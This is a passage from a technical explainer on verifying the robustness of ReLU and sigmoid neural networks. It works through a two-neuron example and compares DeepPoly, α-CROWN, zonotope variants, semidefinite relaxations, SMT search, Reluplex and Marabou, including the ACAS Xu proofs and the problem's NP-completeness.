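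DeepPoly finds a neuron's range by replacing each earlier neuron in the formula with its own bound, layer by layer, until only inputs remain. In the two-layer example, the chords give a1 ≤ ½·h1 + 1 and a2 ≤ ½·h2 + 1. Adding them gives g ≤ ½·(h1 + h2) + 2 = x1 + 2, which is at most 3. Both lower bounds are zero, so g ≥ 0. The second ReLU is therefore stable, and DeepPoly proves the exact minimum margin of 1.

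Both 0 and h are valid lower bounds on ReLU(h), but keeping both would be impractical because a neuron that adds p unstable ReLUs with positive weights would have 2^p possible lower bounds. Even with one lower and one upper bound per neuron, finding a single neuron's range takes time proportional to n²·L, where n is the largest number of neurons in a layer and L is the number of layers.

Singh and colleagues compared DeepPoly with DeepZ, which uses affine forms, on the correctly classified images among the first 100 MNIST test images. At ε = 0.01, on a network with 1,810 hidden neurons in nine layers, DeepPoly proved robustness for 69 per cent of the images and DeepZ for 46 per cent. On a wider network with 4,106 neurons, DeepPoly proved 79 per cent and DeepZ 58 per cent. DeepPoly was also up to four times as fast on these networks and found fewer unstable neurons. The difference was greatest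 on a tanh network at ε = 0.015, where DeepPoly proved 94 per cent and DeepZ 1 per cent.

DeepPoly was slower than DeepZ on convolutional networks, because DeepZ's affine forms make better use of the many zero weights. On a network of 34,688 neurons trained to be provably robust, both verifiers proved 97 per cent of cases at ε = 0.1. DeepPoly took 50 seconds per image and DeepZ took 5. At ε = 0.2, DeepZ proved 79 per cent of cases and DeepPoly proved 78 per cent.

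DeepPoly also does slightly worse on the small network. Above ε = 0.5, it uses a1 ≥ h1 and a2 ≤ λ·(h2 − l), which give a lower bound of 2 − 3ε on the margin. This proves robustness up to ε = 0.667, compared with 0.683 for affine forms. At ε = 0.7, DeepPoly gives the worse margin even though its triangle has an area of 0.56, compared with 0.96 for the affine parallelogram.

### Choosing the slopes by optimisation

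The lower line may have any slope from 0 to 1. α-CROWN, a later version of CROWN, adjusts these slopes to raise the final lower bound instead of choosing them by area. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the verifier computes a bound, uses its gradient to improve the slopes, and repeats. Every choice of slopes gives a sound bound, so the verifier can stop at any time. Each step requires one further pass through the network.

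In the small network at ε = 0.7, only the lower line for a1 and the upper line for a2 affect the minimum margin. A lower line with slope 0 gives a minimum margin of −0.9, and slope 1 gives −0.1. The best slope gives −0.043 and equals λ, the slope used in affine arithmetic. Optimising the slope therefore improves on DeepPoly's choice here, but doesn't give a tighter bound than affine arithmetic.

### Fewer noise symbols

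Merging noise symbols is one way to save time and memory in affine arithmetic, but it loses some precision. A stricter version is the reduced affine form, which has one noise symbol per input coordinate and a single extra term for all errors. With 784 input pixels, each form has 786 numbers, however deep the network is.

*Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2019) applies reduced affine forms to a different kind of classifier, which scores an input by comparing it with selected training examples. In the paper's two-input example, interval arithmetic puts the score in [−9.23, 12.74], so its sign is unknown. The reduced form is about 1.635 − 0.681·e1 + 0.001·e2 + 0.753·er, where er stands for the errors. Its range, [0.20, 3.07], is entirely positive, which proves robustness.

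The error terms in reduced forms add up and never cancel. When computing (a + b) − a, for example, reduced forms count the error in a twice, whereas ordinary affine forms cancel it. Reduced forms therefore suit shallow calculations better than deep networks in which the same errors reach a neuron by several paths.

### Constrained, polynomial and hybrid zonotopes

Constrained zonotopes recover part of the link between a new noise symbol and the old ones. PyRAT keeps the affine form of each unstable ReLU and adds two constraints, a ≥ 0 and a ≥ h. For a1 in the small network at ε = 0.7, the first of these is

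1.029 + 0.6·e1 + 0.6·e2 + 0.171·e3 ≥ 0.

This rules out combinations in which all three symbols are close to −1. The constraints cut the parallelogram down to a triangle. But the verifier can no longer find a range by adding up coefficients, because it must find the lowest value that satisfies every constraint.

Lemesle and colleagues avoid solving this problem exactly. They give each constraint, written as A_k1·e1 + A_k2·e2 + … + b_k ≥ 0, a non-negative weight p_k. For a form with centre c0 and coefficients c_j,

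lower bound = c0 − Σ_k p_k·b_k − Σ_j |c_j − Σ_k p_k·A_kj|.

Setting all the weights to zero gives the ordinary affine bound. Any other non-negative weights also give a sound bound, so PyRAT can improve the weights by gradient steps and stop after any step.

Polynomial zonotopes, which PyRAT also offers, allow products and powers of noise symbols, so their sides can curve. For h between −1 and 1, the polynomial ½·h + ½·h² + 1/16 stays within 1/16 of ReLU(h), while the best straight line has a maximum error of 1/4. A polynomial still can't match ReLU exactly, because ReLU has a kink at 0. The number of terms also grows quickly. With 784 noise symbols, there are 307,720 different products of two symbols, including squares.

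Hybrid zonotopes can represent a ReLU network exactly. They add binary noise symbols, which must be either −1 or 1, to encode whether each neuron is active or inactive. Each ReLU adds one binary symbol, four continuous ones and three constraints, so the representation grows linearly with the number of neurons, but m binary symbols describe up to 2^m separate pieces.

The small network has two binary symbols, so it has four possible pieces. One is empty at ε = 0.7, because h1 and h2 add up to 2·x1 and cannot both be negative. Finding the lowest margin over all the pieces is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem in which some variables must be integers. Lemesle and colleagues report that this limits hybrid zonotopes to small networks. Case splitting in an SMT solver faces the same difficulty.

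### The convex relaxation barrier

Affine forms, DeepPoly, α-CROWN and constrained zonotopes all enclose each ReLU separately, using only the range of its input. The smallest convex shape that contains the graph of ReLU over [l, u] is the triangle with a ≥ 0, a ≥ h and a ≤ λ·(h − l), so every convex enclosure of this kind must contain the whole triangle.

In the small network at ε = 0.7, the combination h1 = 0, a1 = 0, h2 = 1.4 and a2 = 1.543 lies in both triangles, so all these methods must allow a margin of −0.043. By the same argument at other radii, none of them can prove robustness beyond 0.683, although the exact radius is 0.75.

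*A Convex Relaxation Barrier* established this limit for a wide family of verifiers and measured it. Its experiments solved the triangle problem as exactly as possible, which included solving two optimisation problems for every hidden neuron to find its range. This took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table gives certified accuracy on MNIST for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The fast method solves the triangle problem approximately, and the last column is an upper bound on accuracy, found by attacking the networks.

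| Training | ε | Fast method | Best triangle bounds | MILP | Limit from attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 24.2% | 34.3% | 51.3% | 79.6% |
| With adversarial examples | 0.1 | 28.7% | 38.4% | 65.6% | 84.1% |
| To suit the fast method | 0.1 | 81.7% | 82.8% | 85.6% | 86.6% |

The MILP solver has no relaxation error. Although it reached its one-hour limit on some images for the first two networks, it proved far more images robust than the triangle relaxation did. Much of the gap between the number of images proved robust and the number that withstand attacks therefore comes from loose relaxations. This looseness matters little for the third network, whose training favoured weights that the relaxation handles well.

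### Several inputs, or several neurons

One way past the barrier is to bound a neuron's output as a function of all the inputs to its weighted sum, instead of the sum alone. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja and Anderson, 2020) derives the tightest convex relaxation of this type when the inputs fill a box. Its two algorithms run in polynomial time, and the paper reports that they verify significantly more cases than similar methods with modestly more computation.

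This relaxation is exact on the small network. At ε = 0.7, one of its upper bounds is

a2 ≤ x1 − (5/7)·x2 + 0.2.

Because ReLU(x1 − x2) is convex, this bound holds over the whole input square if it holds at the four corners, which it does. Combining it with a1 ≥ x1 + x2 gives a margin of at least 1.3 + (12/7)·x2. Since x2 is at least −0.7, the margin is at least 0.1, which is the true minimum. The chord for a2 had to hold for every input with the same h2, whereas the new bound also uses x2. The same construction works at every radius up to 0.75.

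Another approach encloses several neurons together. The k-ReLU method, from 2019, takes groups of up to k unstable neurons and computes linear constraints that link their inputs and outputs. Treating both neurons of the small network together also gives the exact minimum, because the true set of activations is a convex hexagon. Solving these joint relaxations takes much more computation than solving triangle relaxations.

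*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) proves that even the best convex relaxation of whole layers, rather than smaller groups of neurons, is incomplete. In its example, the first ReLU layer produces activations u1 and u2 that fill a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two thin spikes along the axes that end at (2, 0) and (0, 2). The rest of the network computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, whose true minimum over this shape is 1. Any convex set that contains both spikes also contains the midpoint of their tips, (1, 1), where the formula gives 0, so the relaxation cannot prove a lower bound above 0.

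The error in the bounds can be arbitrarily large, and considering any fixed number of layers together does not remove it. Mao and colleagues show two ways to restore exact bounds. The first rewrites the network as an equivalent one with extra ReLU neurons, whose number grows polynomially. The second divides the input region into convex pieces and analyses each separately. Single-neuron relaxations cannot give exact bounds with the first method, and they need more pieces with the second.

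### Bounds on products of neurons

The conditions a ≥ 0, a − h ≥ 0 and a·(a − h) = 0 exactly describe a ReLU with input h and output a. The last condition forces a or a − h to be zero, and it involves products of unknowns. Semidefinite relaxations represent the product of each pair of quantities as an entry in a matrix and require that matrix to be positive semidefinite, a condition that any matrix of actual products satisfies. These relaxations can link neurons anywhere in the network, so the barrier that limits single-neuron relaxations does not apply to them.

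A doubly non-negative relaxation also requires every entry in the matrix to be at least zero. This requirement is valid because the relaxation describes each neuron by two non-negative quantities, a and a − h, whose products cannot be negative. *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (2022) derives the relaxation from a stricter condition, that the matrix equal B·Bᵀ for some B with no negative entries. The stricter condition makes the formulation exact for ReLU networks, but the resulting problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it quickly in every case.

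*(DNN)^2* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, August 2026) presents a faster way to solve the doubly non-negative relaxation, replacing the n-by-n matrix with two columns of n numbers. On 100 random networks with two inputs, ten hidden neurons and one output, the result matched the exact answer in 95 per cent of cases, while the standard semidefinite relaxation left large gaps. In a separate timing test, the usual solver ran out of memory on a network with 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons, and the new method's running time grew much more slowly.

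The smaller problem is no longer convex, so the solver can stop at a point that is not the true minimum, and its value could be too high to serve as a sound bound. Zhang and colleagues therefore search for a separate certificate that the solution is optimal. This search never certified a wrong solution in their tests, which all used small networks with untrained weights. However, it requires solving a problem as large as the original relaxation, and the method cannot yet produce sound bounds at the sizes its faster solver can handle.

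### Affine images of Euclidean balls

For Euclidean (L2) perturbations, the allowed inputs form a ball. The corners of the smallest box around a ball in n dimensions are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or 28 times for 784 pixels. α-CROWN's ReLU lines must hold over a box of neuron ranges, which includes many combinations of neuron values that no input produces.

SDP-CROWN (2025) added an ellipsoid to the box and used semidefinite relaxation to find tighter bounding lines. Its ellipsoids must line up with the coordinate axes, but multiplying by a weight matrix usually tilts them, so each layer needs a new and often much larger ellipsoid. The method worked well mainly on networks trained to limit how much they amplify changes in their input.

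Chiu and colleagues removed much of this loss by keeping the tilted shape, the set of all Wx + b for x in the previous ellipsoid. They also optimise the slopes for this shape. Doing so exactly would require solving a large semidefinite problem at every step, so they use a simpler sufficient condition that suits graphics processors. The table gives certified accuracy for two convolutional networks trained with adversarial examples.

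| Method | MNIST, L2 radius 0.25 | CIFAR-10, L2 radius 32/255 |
|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 0% | 0.5% |
| SDP-CROWN | 33% | 9% |
| Affine-image propagation | 90.5% | 39.5% |
| Affine-image propagation with branch and bound | 96.5% | 49% |
| Limit from attack | 98.5% | 63.5% |

On the five networks trained without limits on amplification, affine-image propagation alone gained 17 to 57.5 percentage points over the best earlier verifier. On the CIFAR-10 network in the table, it took about 25 seconds per image, compared with 8 for SDP-CROWN. Where training had limited amplification, the gain over SDP-CROWN was only 2 to 11.5 points, because the older ellipsoids were already fairly tight. These gains are for Euclidean perturbations, but Chiu and colleagues also extend the method to other norms, including L-infinity.

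## How does an SMT solver prove that no counterexample exists?

To prove robustness with an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a verifier writes a formula whose solutions are exactly the counterexamples in the region. If the solver shows that the formula has no solution, the network is robust there. The formula describes every ReLU exactly, so it excludes the false points that made affine arithmetic fail on the small network at ε = 0.7. But the solver may have to search through a huge number of combinations of active and inactive neurons.

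### A counterexample as a formula

The formula has one variable for each input, each score, and each neuron's value before and after its ReLU. For the small network at the input (1, 0) with ε = 0.7, it requires all of the following to hold at once:

- Input bounds: 0.3 ≤ x1 ≤ 1.7 and −0.7 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.7
- Linear equations for the layers: h1 = x1 + x2, h2 = x1 − x2, y1 = a1 + 1.5 and y2 = a2
- A two-way choice for the first ReLU: either h1 ≥ 0 and a1 = h1, or h1 ≤ 0 and a1 = 0
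- The same choice for the second ReLU, with h2 and a2
- The negated property: y2 ≥ y1

The last line is the negation of the property to be proved. It means that class 2 scores at least as high as class 1. With more classes, the line becomes "y2 ≥ y1 or y3 ≥ y1 or …", since an input for which any other class scores at least as high as class 1 is a counterexample.

If the solver returns "satisfiable", it also gives a value for every variable, and the values of x1 and x2 are the counterexample. If it returns "unsatisfiable", no input in the region changes the answer. The annual verification competition uses the same convention. As Ladner and colleagues explain, each specification file describes a counterexample, and a tool proves the property by showing that the file's constraints are unsatisfiable. The first version of the file format was a subset of SMT-LIB, the standard input language of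 SMT solvers.

### The small network in four cases

A ReLU's phase is active if it passes its input on and inactive if it returns zero. Once every ReLU's phase is fixed, the network is a single linear formula, and we can use ordinary algebra to determine whether a counterexample exists. The small network has two ReLUs, so there are four combinations of phases to check.

| Phase of h1 | Phase of h2 | Margin | At ε = 0.7 |
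|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | 1.5 + 2·x2 | At least 0.1, because x2 ≥ −0.7 |
| Active | Inactive | 1.5 + h1 | At least 1.5, because h1 ≥ 0 |
| Inactive | Active | 1.5 − h2 | At least 0.1, because h2 = h1 − 2·x2 ≤ 1.4 |
| Inactive | Inactive | 1.5 | Impossible: h1 + h2 = 2·x1 would be at most 0, but x1 ≥ 0.3 |

The margin is positive in every combination that can occur, so 0.7 is a certified radius. Affine arithmetic could not certify any radius above about 0.683.

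The same four cases work at other radii. In the two cases with h2 active, the margin is at least 1.5 − 2ε, which is positive for every ε below 0.75, the exact radius. At ε = 0.8, the case with both neurons active includes the counterexample (1, −0.8), where the margin is −0.1. The solver returns this input or another counterexample.

### Searching over phases

Listing every combination of phases works for two ReLUs, but a network with 300 ReLUs has 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. SMT solvers avoid most of this work by testing partial combinations. If the constraints contradict each other after the solver has fixed ten phases, all 2^290 ways of fixing the remaining phases fail too.

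The standard scheme for this search is DPLL(T). DPLL is an algorithm from the early 1960s, named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, that searches for true-or-false values satisfying a logical formula. The T stands for a theory, which here is linear arithmetic over the real numbers. The solver gives each ReLU a true-or-false variable that is true when the neuron is active, then repeats these steps:

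1. Choose a ReLU that has no phase yet and give it one. This is a case split, since the solver may have to come back and try the other phase.
2. Apply any recorded rules that now force the phases of other ReLUs.
3. Pass the linear constraints for the phases fixed so far to a linear-arithmetic solver, which decides whether they have a common solution.
4. If they have none, work out which phases caused the contradiction and record a conflict clause, a rule stating that this combination of phases is impossible.
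5. Backtrack by undoing choices until the new rule no longer conflicts with the remaining ones, then continue.

The solver returns "satisfiable" when every ReLU has a phase and the linear constraints still have a solution. It returns "unsatisfiable" when it reaches a contradiction and has no choices left to undo.

The linear-arithmetic solver can also determine a neuron's phase (active or inactive). *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) gives an example with two hidden neurons. Its verifier, NeuralSAT, first assumes that one neuron is inactive and reaches a contradiction, so that neuron must be active. The other neuron's input is then at least 0.5, so that neuron must be active too. With both neurons active, the solver finds another contradiction and stops, without trying the case where the second neuron is inactive.

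### What a conflict clause saves

The small network at ε = 0.7 shows how much depends on finding the real cause of a contradiction. For a ReLU without a phase, suppose the solver keeps only the constraints a ≥ 0 and a ≥ h, which hold in both phases. It starts by making the first neuron active. The constraints still have a solution, because nothing yet limits a2 from above. It then makes the second neuron active, which adds a2 = h2, so

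a1 − a2 ≥ h1 − h2 = 2·x2 ≥ −1.4.

A counterexample requires a1 − a2 to be −1.5 or lower, so this is a contradiction. The derivation uses a1 ≥ h1, which holds whether or not the first neuron is active. The contradiction therefore does not depend on the first choice, and the conflict clause is "the second neuron is not active".

The solver undoes both choices and makes the second neuron inactive. Then a2 = 0 and the margin is a1 + 1.5, which is at least 1.5. This is a second contradiction, and there are no choices left to undo, so the formula is unsatisfiable. The two contradictions cover all four cases. If the solver had recorded the clause "the two neurons are not both active" instead, it would have had to test the second neuron's active phase again with the first neuron inactive.

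*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) automates this analysis. When linear constraints contradict each other, some weighted sum of them always gives an impossible statement, such as "−0.1 is at least 0". PICID traces each constraint in that sum back to the phases it came from and puts only those phases in the clause. Earlier verifiers found useful clauses by repeatedly running a linear solver on smaller sets of constraints, which takes longer.

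Conflict clauses also make it worthwhile to restart a search that is stuck. The solver drops all its choices but keeps the clauses, so it can try the ReLUs in a different order without repeating earlier failures. Duong and colleagues report that clause learning and restarts together let NeuralSAT solve 53 per cent more problems on a hard benchmark.

### General-purpose solvers on real networks

In principle, any SMT solver that supports linear arithmetic can take the formula unchanged. Katz, Barrett and colleagues tried this in *Reluplex* (2017) with four leading SMT solvers on two networks of 300 ReLUs each. The eight problems were simple checks of whether a certain output could reach a certain value, and all had solutions. With four hours per problem, CVC4 and Z3 solved none, while Yices and MathSat solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and integer programs, solved three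 in about a second each and ran out of time on the other five. According to its logs, it needed case splits only on those five.

Katz and colleagues attribute the SMT solvers' results to two causes. The solvers had no built-in treatment of ReLU, so they split on each neuron as they would on any other "either … or" condition. They also computed with exact fractions, which is much slower than the rounded arithmetic that Gurobi uses.

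*Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) uses Z3 differently. Its method replaces the continuous region around an input with a finite set of points, which the user defines through "manipulations", small steps that each change some of the values in a layer. The solver then searches exhaustively for a sequence of steps that changes the class. The search can start at the input or at a hidden layer, and it proceeds one layer at a time, refining the region as it goes. The method does not depend on ReLU being piecewise linear, so it also works with other activation functions. The paper applies it to image classifiers, including networks for the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet competition.

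The guarantee depends on the steps being small enough. Huang and colleagues call a manipulation minimal if checking its two ends is enough to detect any change of class between them. If every manipulation is minimal, the search finds a counterexample whenever one exists in the region. If not, as Katz and colleagues object, a step can start and end in the correct class but skip a thin strip of misclassified inputs in between. Digital images have a natural smallest step, since each pixel takes one of 256 values. But even if each of 784 pixels may change by only one level up or down, there are 3^784 possible images, or about 10^374. Huang and colleagues describe exhaustive search in such unit steps as impractical.

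### Reluplex

Katz and colleagues kept the region continuous and changed the linear solver. They started with the simplex method, a standard way to decide whether linear constraints have a solution. It gives every variable a trial value and keeps all the equations true throughout, but allows some variables to lie outside their bounds. It then corrects these variables one at a time. To raise a variable that is too low, it changes another variable that appears in the same equation and still has room to move. If no other variable has room to correct an out-of-bounds variable, the constraints have no solution.

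Reluplex, whose name combines ReLU and simplex, treats a ReLU's input h and output a as separate variables. Their trial values may temporarily violate a = ReLU(h), just as trial values in the simplex method may violate bounds. Once all the bounds hold, Reluplex picks a violated ReLU and changes h or a so that a = ReLU(h). This may push some variable out of bounds again, so Reluplex alternates between correcting bounds and correcting ReLUs.

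The table shows a possible run on the small network at ε = 0.8. The bounds are 0.2 ≤ x1 ≤ 1.8, −0.8 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.8 and a1 − a2 ≤ −1.5, and the equations h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 = x1 − x2 hold in every row.

| Change | x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | a1 | a2 | a1 − a2 | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | x1 too low, a1 − a2 too high |
| Raise x1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | a1 − a2 too high, both ReLUs |
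| Raise a2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 | Both ReLUs |
| Set a1 to match h1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | −1.5 | Second ReLU |
| Set h2 to match a2 | 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 | −1.5 | x2 too low, first ReLU |
| Raise x2 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1 | 2.5 | −1.5 | Both ReLUs |
| Set a1 to match h1 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.7 | −1.5 | Second ReLU |
| Set a2 to match h2 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.8 | −1.6 | Nothing |

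The last row is the counterexample (1, −0.8), and Reluplex has found it without a single case split.

At ε = 0.7 there is no counterexample, so the repairs would go on forever. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each ReLU and splits on a ReLU when its count reaches five, a limit that Katz and colleagues chose by experiment. Most ReLUs never reach this limit, which keeps the number of splits down. Splitting fixes the neuron's phase, so it needs no more repairs. A network has finitely many ReLUs, so the procedure always ends, and Katz and colleagues prove that it is sound and complete when the arithmetic is exact.

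When Reluplex finds a contradiction, it can also undo several splits at once. Suppose it has made eight nested splits and a variable's lower bound now exceeds its upper bound. If both bounds follow from the first five splits, the last three are irrelevant, and Reluplex undoes them without trying their other phases.

### What Reluplex proved about ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system takes measurements of another aircraft (the intruder) and gives one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The original design looked up its advisories in a table, whose size of more than 2 gigabytes was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. An array of 45 neural networks could replace the table and take up less than 3 megabytes.

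Each network has five inputs: the distance to the intruder, two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. It has six hidden layers, with 300 ReLUs in total, and five outputs. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

Testers had run the table-based system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations cannot cover every input to a network. Katz and colleagues therefore checked ten properties, each over a continuous region of inputs. The table lists six of these properties.

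| Situation and required behaviour | Networks | Result | Case splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, out of time for 4 | 1,522,384 |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 372,903 |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 52,080 |
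| Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 23,940 |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Out of time | Not given |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 116,697 |

Reluplex proved the other four properties, each for one network. The 41 proofs in the first row took about 110 hours in total. They averaged about 37,000 splits per network, a tiny fraction of the 2^300 combinations of phases.

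The 35 violations in the second row were acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice and the property did not account for this. The violation in the last row was a real discrepancy between the network and the original table. Simulations had already shown it, and Katz and colleagues say that retraining will address it.

Reluplex also checked local robustness on one of the networks, using five arbitrary inputs and perturbation radii from 0.01 to 0.1. It proved three of the inputs robust at 0.1. For the other two, it found counterexamples at 0.05 and proved robustness at 0.025. The time rose steeply with the radius. For the slowest input, the proof took 6 seconds at 0.01, 22 minutes at 0.05 and four hours at 0.1.

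These proofs cover the networks' advice. Showing that aircraft following this advice avoid collisions would need a separate proof about how the aircraft move. Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic for speed. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding error and corrected it when it grew too large, but they note that this did not guarantee soundness. The 45 networks have remained a standard test, and the 2026 competition included 186 verification problems about them.

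### Marabou

Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, began as a reimplementation of the same procedure. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes its design. A preprocessor first simplifies the formula and tightens the bounds on its variables. The search then splits on ReLUs as needed, while a separate component computes bounds layer by layer and passes them to the search each time the search reaches a new combination of phases.

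For each ReLU, the preprocessor adds a variable equal to a − h, which is never negative. The solver can then make the neuron active by setting this variable's upper bound to zero, or inactive by setting a's upper bound to zero. Case splits therefore change only bounds, so the simplex method doesn't have to rebuild its working table from scratch, as it would if they added equations. Wu and colleagues found that this more than halved the running time of the simplex component.

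By default, Marabou now uses DeepSoI instead of Reluplex's repair procedure. DeepSoI adds up how much the trial values violate each ReLU and tries to reduce this total to zero, at which point the values describe a real run of the network. Reluplex repairs one ReLU at a time, and each repair may break another, whereas DeepSoI takes all the ReLUs into account at every step. Because the search includes random choices, Marabou can run several copies on the same problem and take the first answer. When DeepSoI makes no progress, Marabou splits on the ReLU that has most influenced the total.

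Duong and colleagues criticise Reluplex and Marabou for giving up much of what makes SMT solvers efficient. Both handle case splits close to the linear solver, so they do not build up conflict clauses the way a full DPLL(T) solver does. PICID addresses this by using Marabou only for linear arithmetic and leaving the search over phases to CaDiCaL, an existing Boolean satisfiability (SAT) solver.

Marabou came second in the 2023 competition and scored highest among the verifiers that ran without a graphics processor. It was not among the 13 tools in the 2026 competition. NeuralSAT, which follows the DPLL(T) scheme, came fourth that year.

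### Sigmoid networks

A sigmoid has no linear pieces, so fixing a phase does not reduce it to a linear equation as it does for a ReLU. dReal and iSAT are SMT solvers for formulas that contain nonlinear functions such as the exponential. Both keep an interval for each variable and use the constraints to shrink it, working from inputs to outputs and from outputs to inputs. For s = sigmoid(t) with t between −1 and 1, s must lie between 0.269 and 0.731. If another constraint requires s ≥ 0.6, then t must be at least 0.405, and its interval shrinks to [0.405, 1]. When no interval shrinks any further, the solver splits one in half and examines each half separately. If every branch ends with an empty interval, the formula is unsatisfiable, which proves robustness as conclusively as it would for a ReLU network.

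A positive answer is weaker because the solver stops cutting when the intervals are very small, and at that point it may have only a near-solution. dReal reports that the formula is satisfiable if its constraints are loosened by a small amount, δ, that the user chooses. The user can run the network on the resulting input to check whether it is a real counterexample. If it is not, the result is inconclusive, and the user can try again with a smaller δ.

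Another approach replaces the sigmoid with linear constraints and refines them when necessary. Katz and colleagues describe a version from 2010 that handled networks with at most 20 hidden neurons. Marabou 2.0 uses a related method for sigmoid and tanh. It starts with linear constraints that contain the whole curve, so a result of "unsatisfiable" proves that no counterexample exists. If the solver finds a solution that does not lie on the true curve, Marabou adds constraints that exclude it and runs the solver again.

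### Why the problem is NP-complete

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample in a region is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, in the sense that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

Sälzer and Lange (2022) show in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that the problem is in NP by using the ReLU phases as the short proof. Once every phase is known, only a linear program remains, which computers can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

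To show that the problem is as hard as any in NP, they translate a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "X1 or X2 or not X3", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. The network has an input between 0 and 1 for each of the n variables, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. It computes

y = |x1 − ½| + … + |xn − ½| − (a penalty for each clause).

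Each absolute value is a sum of two ReLUs, ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½). The penalty for the example clause is ReLU(1 − x1 − x2 − (1 − x3)). When all the inputs are 0 or 1, this equals 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true.

The absolute values add up to at most n/2, and they reach n/2 only when every input is 0 or 1. So y reaches n/2 only at a true/false assignment that makes every penalty zero, and such an assignment solves the formula. This becomes a robustness problem for a network with just one hidden layer when y is the score of one class and the other class has a constant score of n/2. The allowed inputs form the region of radius ½ around the point where every input is ½. At that point y is zero, so the network predicts the constant class, and a counterexample exists in the region exactly when the 3-SAT formula has a solution.

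Katz and colleagues had published a similar translation in *Reluplex*, but Sälzer and Lange found an error in it. A part of the network meant to force each input close to 0 or 1 also allowed values in the middle. With every input at ½, the three terms of any clause add up to 1.5, so every clause counts as true, even in a formula with no solution. The result was still correct, and Sälzer and Lange repaired the proof.

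NP-completeness means that, unless P = NP, no complete verifier can run in polynomial time on every network. A trained network may still be much easier to verify than the networks in the translation, which encode logical puzzles. The ACAS Xu proofs showed this for networks with 300 ReLUs. The limit does not apply to incomplete verifiers. Affine arithmetic can run in polynomial time on every network because it may return "unknown".

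Checking a counterexample takes one run of the network, but a proof of robustness from Marabou is a tree with a branch for every case split. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the size of such a proof could be exponential in the number of neurons.

Sälzer and Lange also prove that the problem takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, however large the rest of the network is, because a network with k ReLUs requires solving at most 2^k linear programs. For robustness in a small region, only the unstable neurons count towards k, since every other ReLU has the same phase throughout the region. Each neuron that a verifier proves stable in advance therefore halves the maximum number of linear programs.

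## How do affine bounds and SMT search work together?

Verifiers combine affine bounds with an SMT search to get exact answers with fewer case splits. Some call a solver only when the bounds alone can't prove robustness, or use the bounds to fix neurons' phases before the search starts. Others recompute the bounds each time the search fixes another phase. Verifiers can also solve a simplified problem, test any counterexample on the real network, and refine the simplification if the counterexample is false.

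### Bounds first, solver second

In the simplest combination, the verifier uses affine forms to compute a lower bound on the margin and stops if the bound is positive. Otherwise, it gives the exact formula to a solver, along with the neuron ranges it has already computed. On the small network, affine forms prove robustness for every ε below 0.683. For larger ε, the solver proves robustness up to 0.75 and finds a counterexample beyond that.

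*Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) presents RefineZono, which works this way when it runs as a complete verifier. It computes the bounds with DeepZ's affine forms and solves the exact problem with a MILP solver rather than an SMT solver.

The paper compares three kinds of bounds on an MNIST network with 160 neurons at ε = 0.03, a radius at which DeepZ alone proves fewer than 40 per cent of the images robust. All three versions of the verifier proved 85 per cent robust. They took an average of 28 seconds per image with affine bounds, 35 seconds with bounds from linear programming, and 123 seconds with interval bounds. Linear programming gives tighter ranges than affine arithmetic, but they took more time to compute than they saved.

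RefineZono also proved a property of one ACAS Xu network that had been hard for earlier verifiers. It split the input region into 6,300 smaller regions and finished in 227 seconds, more than four times as fast as the best earlier verifier.

### Fixing phases before the search

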